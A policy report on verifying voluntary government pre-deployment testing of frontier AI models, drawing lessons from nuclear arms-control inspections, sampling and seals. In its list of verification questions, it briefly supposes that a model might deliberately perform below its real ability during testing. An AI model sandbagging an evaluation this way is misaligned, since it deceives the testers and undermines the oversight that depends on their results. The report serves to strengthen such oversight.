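# Verifying voluntary pre-deployment access agreements between AI developers and governments

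## What do the access agreements promise, and what would there be to verify?

Under an access agreement, a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) voluntarily lets a government body test a model, usually before the public can use it. In the United States, that body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. In Britain, it is the AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreements with CAISI, and at least OpenAI and Anthropic also work with AISI. Neither office can order a company to hand over a model. Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from short announcements.

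The arrangement requires a good deal of trust. The company picks the model that the testers see, sets it up for them, and later runs the public product on computers they do not control. A reassuring test result therefore supports a decision about the public product only if that product is what was tested. The company also worries that a tester with deep access could leak a very valuable file, and the government has reason to fear that a company that learns the test questions will prepare for them.

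### Weights, snapshots and served configurations

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers (usually many billions) that the developer's computers adjust during training. The weights are a huge computer file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without the developer's filters or permission.

Developers save versions of a model as they train it, and they often train it further to correct faults or add skills. Each fixed version of the weights is called a snapshot. Two snapshots from the same month can have the same product name but differ in what they can do or refuse to do.

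Users reach a snapshot only through a larger system. The developer adds a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation), filters that block some requests and answers, and tools such as web search. Routing software selects which of several models should answer, and serving software runs the whole system. The weights and all these other parts make up the served configuration, and a change in any of them can change the answer. Suppose a model writes a working break-in program for a tester in March and refuses the same request in April. The developer may have trained a new snapshot, or may have switched on a filter and left the weights unchanged. The tester cannot tell which from the refusal alone. The difference matters because, if only the filter changed, anyone who gets around it can still use the March model.

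Governments want access to models before release because a release is hard to undo, and can't be undone once the developer has published the weights. The threat of cyberattacks has influenced Washington most. Gold recalls in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN story on the politics of AI oversight, that Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Early access lets officials warn the people who run power grids and hospitals. It also allows tests that only a government can run. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave Gold the example of checking whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

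### From the summits to the 2026 agreements

The agreements grew out of international summits. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, leading developers accepted in principle that governments should take part in testing their models before and after release. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to assess their models' risks before deployment and, where appropriate, to consider outside evaluations, including by their home governments. These were political statements that did not provide for inspection, and critics dispute whether every company has kept to them.

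The first American agreements followed in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with what was then the US AI Safety Institute, giving it access to major new models before and after their public release. The Commerce Department had created the institute in November 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). By November 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). This report uses the older and better-known abbreviation, CAISI, for all periods.

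On 5 May 2026 CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is only a few paragraphs long, but it is the fullest official account of what any of the American agreements contain. The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before they are public, assess them again after deployment, and do related research. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that the developers had not released. Developers "frequently" supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified settings.

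The sentence about safeguards matters most for verification. A tester who wants to know the worst a model could do has to get past its refusals, and the quickest way is for the developer to supply a variant with refusals and filters turned down or off. But that variant is, by design, never released to the public. The better the test is at showing raw capability, the more the government depends on the developer's word about how the variant relates to the product. The figure of 40 evaluations does not help, because NIST did not break it down by model or developer, or describe how the centre confirmed what it was testing.

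The older deals changed at the same time. NIST wrote that the parties had renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships as ongoing under "updated MOUs". Neither account describes the changes. NIST presented the xAI agreement as new, but xAI had already signed one with the institute by March 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). It is not publicly known whether the 2026 document replaced that agreement or added to it.

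Gold reports that the centre deleted the announcement from its website a few days later, at the request of the White House, which objected that it would conflict with a planned executive order. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public. In June the centre was told to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. The pause seems to have lasted. In November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News, which carried the same Associated Press investigation, added that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Testing has continued, as far as outsiders can tell, but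 they no longer have the reports from which they might have judged it.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June 2026. He had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). Section 3 of the final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers access to models in about a page and a half.

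Trump gave the job to the Treasury, the Department of War (through the director of the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had 60 days. They must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, among other bodies. CAISI, which held all the existing agreements, does not appear in the section.

Under subsection (a), the departments are to build a classified benchmark (a standard set of scored tasks) for advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The definition does not include biological or chemical risks, so a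 model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it, though CAISI could still examine such a model under its own agreements.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the head of the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside technical expert able to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, help assess the standards. This would help with errors in the government's benchmark, but would not by itself show whether the developer had supplied the right model.

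Under the voluntary framework in subsection (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

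The order counts the 30 days back from the developer's release to partners, which comes before the public release. The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) describes a 30-day review window before release, which a reader would naturally take to mean release to the public. If a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 October and to everyone else in mid-November, the government's access could begin on 1 September. It could also begin on 28 September, because the order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum. In the six weeks between the two releases, the developer may well train a new snapshot, partly in response to what the partners find, and section 3 does not call for a second review.

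The order assures developers that access will be subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These cover most of what a company would fear from an inspection, including a government employee stealing the model weights. But the order does not specify what these requirements would be in practice, and section 5 states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. A company that wants a remedy for a leak has to find it in its own agreement or in other law.

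Subsection (c) rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, so under this order a developer can decline to take part and still release its model. But the government has other ways to influence releases. Gold describes how the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable, and the White House asked OpenAI to release its most advanced model only to partners the government had approved. Both disputes ended with the models widely available. CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but the evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. Companies therefore have reasons to cooperate that the agreements don't mention, but they also have a reason to be careful about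 what they show if a bad result might stop a launch.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 a White House official announced that the framework was complete and on time but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported the same confirmation with no more detail. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but The Next Web reported that the framework itself is not and that the official saw no need to "broadcast" it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who expected no public release, with details going only to companies in the process.

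Nobody has officially named those companies. In late August, the NSA's deputy director described the agency's key role in the new programme but did not say who was participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). People familiar with the matter told Gold that even inside the companies there was confusion about which types of model the review would cover.

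CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for it under the freedom of information law and received 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists could still find no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for choosing trusted partners. As of early December 2026 there is no sign that the framework has been published, though the lawsuit may yet produce more.

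Two later American initiatives add reporting and auditing but, as publicly described, no government access to models. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord commits them to internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and oversight by a committee of the board. It is also voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. The following month a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter and gave itself 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), one of its vice chairs is to build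 a system through which developers report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks early. The accord's outside auditors could one day help confirm which model a company gave the government, but the published summaries don't include this among their tasks.

### The British arrangement

Like CAISI, AISI relies on voluntary cooperation from developers and has no regulatory powers of its own. By Transformer's count, it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI has roughly 30 people and about $15 million in funding.

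*How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, a short note from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies gave the institute "in-depth" access, including non-public tooling and details of their safeguards, so that its researchers could look for ways around the safeguards. The note gives less detail on terms than the American order does. It contains no threshold for which models are tested, no number of days, and no list of protections for the developer. It also doesn't explain how the institute confirms which snapshot of a model it is testing.

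The British side differs most in what reaches the public afterwards. Developers publish a model card or system card with each major model, describing its tests and known weaknesses. Transformer notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is decent evidence that the British testers have enough access to find real faults, and that companies act on some of them. It is weaker evidence about the deployed product, because the developer decides what goes into the card. The two institutes have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing, so CAISI may have contributed to findings credited only to AISI.

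### Kinds of access

"Access" covers several quite different things. The table sets out the main kinds and what the official American and British texts disclose about each.

| Kind of access | What the tester can do | What the tester still cannot tell | What official texts disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | Send prompts to the model and read the answers | Which snapshot and which filters produced an answer | Any test of behaviour needs at least this |
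| Safeguards-removed variant | See dangerous abilities that refusals would hide | Whether the variant has the same underlying abilities as the product | Developers supply it "frequently" (NIST) |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on the tester's own examples, to bring out abilities that prompts miss | Whether the starting snapshot was the right one | No mention |
| Internal documents and tools | Compare the developer's account with the tester's own results | Whether the documents are complete | Non-public tooling and safeguard details (AI Security Institute) |
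| Weights | Run the model independently and examine its inner workings | Whether the developer later serves the same weights | No mention |

Deeper access tells a government more about the model it receives, but much less about other models. Even a full copy of the weights wouldn't show what the company serves to the public a month later. To check that, the government would need some further link, such as a hash (a short digital fingerprint of a file, which changes if any bit of the file changes) that both sides could compare with whatever is running on the company's machines.

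The May announcement refers to testing in a classified environment. For this, either the developer sends the model to the government's computers, which puts the weights at risk, or the government sends its prompts to the developer's computers over a protected connection, which puts the tests at risk. NIST did not indicate which method the agreements use, and it may vary by developer.

The public texts contain little else about verification. They don't require developers to declare which snapshots exist or to tell testers when the model changes between testing and launch. They also set no standard for how closely a safeguards-removed variant must match the product. The post-deployment assessments that NIST mentions could catch some substitutions, but NIST gave no schedule or method of comparison for them. CAISI's staff include highly skilled technical people who will have thought of these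 problems, and the unpublished agreements may well contain clauses on all of them, as may the withheld framework. But outsiders, including foreign governments and members of the public who want to rely on American test results, can't check whether they do.

Four questions follow, and a government would want an answer to each before it put much weight on a test.

- Is the tested model the deployed one? The answer has to cover the snapshot and the rest of the served configuration, and it has to hold after the launch as well as on the day.
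- Did the developer show everything relevant? A company could supply exactly the model it promised and keep a stronger one for its own use. The American framework begins with a developer coming forward, so the NSA may never get to assess a model that nobody has mentioned.
- Did the model show all it can do? Testers may lack the time or the skill to draw an ability out, and a model may perform below its real level, whether because the developer trained it to or for reasons of its own.
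- Did both sides keep their secrets? The developer needs to know that its weights did not leak, and the government that its test questions did not end up in the next round of training.

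## What standard of proof did arms control accept, and how well did it work?

Governments have been checking each other's compliance with nuclear arms agreements for more than fifty years, but never with certainty. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) says that no treaty is "100% verifiable" and that some cheating may always go unnoticed. Negotiators argued about how much could go unnoticed before it did real harm. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute raised the same question in its foreword to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification, and remarked that people who disagree about verification often really disagree about whether arms control is desirable at all.

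### Effective verification

The best-known standard comes from Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser and negotiator in the Reagan administration. As Gottemoeller (2020) paraphrases it in *The New START Verification Regime*, effective verification must reveal a violation early enough for the other side to respond before the violator gains a strategic advantage.

A treaty can meet this standard even if some violations would go undetected. Suppose a treaty allows two countries 700 ready-to-fire missiles each. If one country hides a single extra missile, the balance barely changes. Building 300 extra would change the balance, but it would also take factories, crews and bases, and the other country would probably notice some of this activity well before the missiles were ready. The treaty is effectively verifiable if that gives the other country enough time to respond.

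In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time. Reagan's officials thought this standard was too lax. They believed that the Soviet Union might break rules even where it gained no military benefit, and that ignoring such violations would be politically damaging, so their "effective" standard was meant to cover smaller violations too. In practice, the two standards were much alike. When Nitze defended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty before the Senate in 1988, he promised "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force for any length of time without American officials seeing some sign of it.

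Someone still has to decide which violations are significant, a judgement the Congressional Research Service describes as political rather than technical. Detection is of little use to a government that will not act on it. Many American critics opposed the treaties of the 1970s and 1980s because they expected the United States to catch the Soviet Union cheating and then lack the weapons or the will to respond.

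### Quantity, time and probability

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has expressed this kind of standard in numbers. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the agency checks that they do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian uses to bombs. It calls these checks safeguards.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The time limit for detecting a diversion depends on how long a country would need to turn the material into bomb parts, which is seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Baker's *Nuclear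 Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that inspectors therefore typically visit stores every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. For the most sensitive material, Baker reports, the agency aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion from a declared site.

These numbers are conventions, and critics dispute them. Some argue that a country could build a bomb with an eighth to half of the official quantity. Others argue that modern enrichment plants work faster than the time limits allow for.

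Inspectors don't have time to measure every container precisely, so they measure a random sample. The agency's basic formula for the size of the sample is

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

where N is the number of items in the store, d is the smallest number of items that a cheat would have to falsify to get the quantity that matters, and β is the chance the agency will accept of missing every one of them. The reasoning behind it is short. If inspectors check a fraction f of the items, each false item escapes with a probability of about 1 − f, and all d of them escape with a probability of about (1 − f)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for f gives the fraction to check.

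Take a store of 200 cans, each holding 0.8 kg of plutonium. To collect 8 kg, a cheat has to empty 10 cans and fill them with something else. If the agency accepts a 5% chance of missing all ten, then 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.741, and 200 × (1 − 0.741) comes to about 51.8. Inspectors round up and check 52 cans. (The formula is an approximation. The exact chance of missing all ten with 52 checks is about 4.5%.)

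The answer depends heavily on how many items the cheat has to falsify.

| False items among 200 | Items to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 190 |
| 2 | 156 |
| 5 | 91 |
| 10 | 52 |
| 20 | 28 |
| 50 | 12 |

Checking a small sample works well against someone who needs to cheat on a large scale but is close to useless against someone who needs only one item. If a developer secretly replaced a model on half of the machines that serve it, inspectors who could recognise the right model would need to check only a handful of machines. If the developer misdescribed one of 200 declared snapshots, inspectors would have to examine nearly all of them to be confident of finding it.

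The formula also assumes that an inspector who examines a false item always recognises it, which the IAEA knows is optimistic. A country might take a little material from every can, which a quick weighing would miss, so inspectors measure many cans roughly and a few precisely. Sampling also cannot cover cans that the country never declared.

The public documents on the access agreements contain no numbers like these. The classified threshold for a covered frontier model may play a similar role to the significant quantity, since it marks the level of ability that worries officials. But nobody has published how quickly the government should detect that a model has been swapped, or what probability of missing the swap it would accept.

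### Inspections under the missile treaties

The first American and Soviet limits on long-range missiles, agreed in 1972, relied on national technical means, which are satellites, radars and other equipment that one country uses to watch another from outside its territory. The Soviet Union had rejected inspections because it feared espionage.

The INF Treaty of 1987 went much further. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It was also the first treaty to let American inspectors work on Soviet soil (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). The two countries gave each other detailed data on the banned missiles, announced when they would move or destroy them, and opened the sites that had housed them to inspection. Each also kept a permanent post outside one of the other's missile assembly plants. Baker counts three plants with such posts under the INF Treaty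 and its successor START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons.

About 30 monitors lived near each plant and watched it without going inside. Anything big enough to hold a banned missile had to be announced in advance and leave through one of a few gates, where the monitors could measure it and, if necessary, X-ray it. A fence with sensors or cameras covered the rest of the perimeter. The American team was at Votkinsk, northeast of Moscow, because the Americans worried that the plant might make banned medium-range missiles under cover of its legal long-range ones. By 2009 the monitoring had gone on for almost 20 years at considerable expense, and according to Gottemoeller the team was seeing no new missiles of the banned type. The Americans agreed to drop the monitoring from the next treaty.

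START allowed 28 inspections a year, of 12 types, across 70 facilities in four countries. New START, which came into force in February 2011, allowed 18 a year for 35 Russian sites, according to The Moscow Times (2010). Ten of these were at working missile, submarine and bomber bases, and eight were at places such as storage depots that held only weapons not ready for use. Marshall Billingslea, President Trump's arms control envoy in 2020, called the result "very weak". Gottemoeller, who had been the chief American negotiator and was defending her own work, replied that a single base inspection now did the job of several older ones and disrupted the base less. American commanders had complained that bases practically had to shut down, sometimes for days, whenever foreign inspectors came.

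New START also counted warheads more exactly than START had. START assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, so it counted every American submarine missile as carrying eight even though some carried no more than four. Under New START each side declared the real number on each missile. Inspectors then chose a missile at short notice and counted the objects on its nose under a soft cover, which could hide their design but had to leave them countable. Each missile and bomber also had a serial number that the other side could track. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026), Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left Votkinsk, so that satellites could follow it.

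Both countries used all 18 of their inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* reports that by early 2021 they had carried out a combined 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications, or about 66 notifications per inspection. Most of what each side learned through the treaty therefore came from the other side's own statements, and inspectors checked a small sample of them.

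A declaration is useful even if the country making it may be lying. If Russia gave only a total number of missiles, the United States would need to know about most Russian bases to prove the total false. If Russia lists the missiles at every base, a visit to one base can expose a lie. Baker also cites a case from the IAEA's files, in which Syria's atomic energy agency had bought large quantities of the mineral barite and told the IAEA that it was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals. But the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA later judged was very likely a secret reactor.

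New START ended because of a political dispute over matters outside the treaty. According to the State Department (2025), Russia stopped cooperating with inspections in 2022, then stopped sending data and notifications after announcing in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty. The United States withheld its own data in return. Vladimir Putin's conditions for coming back included an end to American support for Ukraine. Russia later offered to respect the main limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification, but the United States did not respond, and the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026 (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026).

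Even without inspections, the State Department judged that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the limits, but may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) attributes this finding to national technical means. Inspections had allowed more definite findings. Still, this one probably met Nitze's standard, since a few warheads above the limit of 1,550 would not have given Russia a strategic advantage.

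### How the INF violation came to light

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001, ten years after the two countries destroyed the last of the banned missiles, but the ban continued. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) recounts that some time after 2010, American officials realised that a Russian ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, was a problem. They noticed it because the United States was still tracking Russian flight tests to see how far the missiles flew.

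Gottemoeller points out that keeping the monitors at Votkinsk would have made no difference, because Russia built the 9M729 somewhere else. Monitors at a plant's gate can check only what leaves that plant, and a country that intends to cheat knows which plant is monitored and can use another.

Washington then had trouble making its case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, it began raising the matter with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in 2014, but did not release the missile's Russian name until late 2017 or details of the evidence until late 2018. *Russian Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that wanted to leave the treaty, says the State Department allegedly withheld details to protect intelligence sources, and Russian officials used the vagueness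 to deny everything. By the time the United States withdrew in August 2019, Russia had deployed several battalions with the missile.

Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate in this case. That seems fair for detection, but the response took years and did not stop the deployment.

The IAEA has likewise been better at monitoring declared sites than at finding secret ones. In about 50 years, no country is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under full safeguards. Inspectors' measurements also showed early on that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities elsewhere without the IAEA noticing. After Iraq came close to building a bomb, governments gave the agency wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

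Even with those powers, the IAEA depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. In Iran, it received tips about at least some of three suspect sites, took samples there, and found traces of processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain. The inspectors turned the intelligence agencies' suspicions into evidence that other governments could accept. The United States had no inspectors to do the same for its claims about Russia's 9M729 missile.

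The IAEA will also leave a question open. For 2021, it had not yet determined whether 60 of the 132 countries under its strongest safeguards were free of undeclared nuclear activity.

### Voluntary promises

All of these checks were treaty obligations, whereas an access agreement is voluntary. The nearest nuclear precedents for that are weaker.

In the autumn of 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw large numbers of short-range nuclear weapons and destroy many of them. These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were parallel promises without a treaty, and neither side gained the right to inspect the other. They let both presidents act very quickly while the Soviet Union was collapsing, but left no good way to settle disputes. Air & Space Forces Magazine has published a list of commitments that Russia is said to have broken, including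 the initiatives. The article is hostile to Russia and gives little detail, but without agreed inspections Russia would also struggle to disprove the charge.

The United States and Russia tried something similar in a 2002 treaty. The Moscow Treaty limited each side to 2,200 deployed long-range warheads but contained no verification provisions and no agreed definition of a warhead, so each country declared a number by its own method. The limit applied only on 31 December 2012, so neither country could break it before then. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that verification was unnecessary because both countries planned to make the cuts anyway. American intelligence agencies agreed that Russia would probably comply, since keeping the extra weapons would be expensive, but they could not have confirmed compliance with confidence once the START inspections ended.

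Relying on an unverified promise of this kind means predicting what the other side will do for its own reasons. That prediction may be good at present, because a developer has plenty of reasons to give CAISI the right model, including its reputation and its wish to stay on good terms with the White House. The prediction becomes less reliable if a bad test result could delay a valuable launch, which is when the government most needs to know whether it has the right model.

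The voluntary-offer agreements come closer to what CAISI and AISI do, because they involve inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to accept safeguards, but they chose to offer some of their civilian plants for inspection. According to Baker, the offer reportedly did much to calm a widespread fear that inspections would put the nuclear industries of countries without nuclear weapons at a commercial disadvantage.

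A nuclear-weapon state decides what material to offer for IAEA safeguards and can withdraw it later, so the IAEA words its conclusions carefully. For a country under its strongest safeguards, it can conclude that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. For the five nuclear-weapon states in 2024, it concluded only that material in "selected facilities" had stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn as their agreements allow (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). This is not evidence about American or Russian bomb-making. A government that has tested a model under an access agreement is in much the same position. It can report on the model the developer offered, and should word its report as carefully as the IAEA does.

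### Baker's case for carrying the lessons to AI

Baker's study is the most detailed attempt to apply the nuclear experience to AI. It concerns treaties between states about the training of large models, under which inspectors would track the specialised chips that such training needs. In Baker's view, verifiers would have to do much as they do in nuclear arms control: deal with both governments and companies, protect secrets, face well-funded cheats, and keep track of equipment that also has many harmless uses.

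For each of the main obstacles, Baker asks whether states once accepted something at least as bad. AI companies and governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Inspections would cost money and interrupt work, but by Baker's rough calculations no more than nuclear inspections do. (The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, about ten times CAISI's whole budget.) There are few precedents or legal powers for inspecting AI, but the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA at first inspected a much narrower set of facilities, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before they allowed inspections of the long-range ones that mattered more.

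Baker therefore recommends that engineers prepare by developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them, and that governments set up a limited verification system early, with powers they can extend quickly when they have the political will.

The nuclear record supports this less firmly than it first appears. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest version of each type of system, but also very few known attempts to cheat these systems. Neither the United States nor Russia seems ever to have tried to keep a long-range arsenal far above the limits, which may be because good verification deterred them or because they didn't want to.

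The access agreements could be the modest first system that Baker recommends. They get companies used to government testers and give the testers practice. But they don't meet the other half of the recommendation, because Executive Order 14409 gives the government no power to require more access later.

### How models differ from missiles

Much of the experience with nuclear arms control applies to chips because they are physical objects, but it is harder to apply to access agreements, which concern models.

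Arms controllers rely on counting. Plutonium is rare, hard to make and radioactive, and if some goes missing, the stock shrinks. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so even a perfect inventory of the declared copies would not reveal an undeclared one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that monitoring a deployed model requires knowing about every running copy, which they consider difficult. They suggest making it very hard for weights to leave a data centre and then watching that data centre closely.

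Missiles also change slowly. The Congressional Research Service expected the data the United States gathered under START to stay useful as long as Russia kept the same missiles in service. A developer can update a model every week and change its system prompt or filters in minutes. The IAEA's most frequent routine inspections are about a month apart. A tester on that schedule could miss several versions of a model.

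Satellite images can't show which model a data centre is running. Developers can also test a new model indoors, without anything as visible as the long test flight that exposed the 9M729 missile. Verifiers therefore can't rely on observing tests remotely, the method that detected the most serious violation in the history of the missile treaties.

AI has no agreed equivalent of a significant quantity. A single copy of a sufficiently dangerous model could be enough to count as one. In that case the inspector is in the top row of the sampling table, where checking a sample saves little work over checking everything. The time available to respond may also be short. A country that steals plutonium still has to build a bomb, but a model that can break into computer networks is ready to use as soon as it is running.

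AI inspectors have some advantages over arms inspectors. They can compare hashes to check whether two copies of a file are identical without seeing the contents, which is a more exact test than any missile inspectors had. They can test a copy of a model while the developer keeps working, whereas a submarine base had to stop work during an inspection. There are also few places to check, since CAISI has agreements with five companies. Finally, government testers can usually open an account and use the public version of a model without giving their real names, but American inspectors could not try out Soviet missiles.

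The biggest advantage of verifying domestic companies is legal authority. Arms inspectors worked in a foreign country that could send them home, as Russia in effect did in 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so Congress could require them to keep records, answer questions and admit inspectors. Their employees can also talk to officials without betraying their country. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well even between rival states, and such measures should work better at home. They also point out that many technical methods designed for treaties would suit domestic regulation, where the likely cheat is a company with far fewer means of deception than a state.

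For now, Washington has chosen not to use most of this power. Britain has less of it, because AISI tests models from the same American companies, and a British court order would be much harder to enforce against weights stored in an American data centre.

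## Where does the link between the tested and the deployed model break?

A government that tests a model in March and wants to rely on the result in June needs to know whether the deployed model is the one it tested. Arms inspectors often face the same problem when they need to know whether a missile or container is the one examined on an earlier visit. They rely on identifying marks, and on seals and cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with the object between visits. The government usually has only the model's name, which the developer can give to a different model at any time.

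### Tags, seals and continuity of knowledge

The 1991 START treaty required a tag for every missile built for a mobile launcher. The US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* describes this tag as a production number that the missile's owner could not reuse. Many of these missiles were kept in launch canisters, so for newly built ones the owner had to number both the canister and the missile's first stage, and declare which numbers went together. Inspectors normally read only the canister number. If the owner later took the missile out to destroy it, inspectors could read the missile's own number and check it against the declared pairing. Monitors at a factory gate learned the number before the missile came out, so the record began at the factory.

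New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* extended the numbers to all long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Each country marked its own weapons with its own technology, and the host's escort chose where the inspector stood to read the mark. The number also had to appear on or near the launcher, which was awkward on a submarine. According to the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *New START BCC Plenary Statements (From BCC VI)* (2013), the two countries were still discussing how to copy a missile's number "directly on" its launcher almost three years after the treaty took effect.

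A number that the owner applies is easy to forge, but it was useful because both countries had a list of every number and where each missile was supposed to be. To pass off an extra missile as a declared one, Russia would have had to give it a number from the list and keep American inspectors from ever seeing that number in two places.

A tag does not reveal whether someone has changed a container's contents, so the IAEA uses seals, which show whether anyone has opened it. The simpler kind is a single-use loop of wire or optical fibre with a unique number and markings. An electronic seal monitors its loop continuously and logs every opening. Inspectors also have to examine the container and how the seal is attached, because a thief might cut through the back of the container and leave the seal intact.

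Seals and cameras preserve what the agency calls continuity of knowledge. If inspectors measured a can of plutonium last year and nobody has opened it since, they don't need to measure it again. Where measuring again would be difficult, the agency normally uses two such safeguards at once. A worker may break a seal by accident or in an emergency, so a broken seal doesn't prove theft. The agency checks by measuring the material again.

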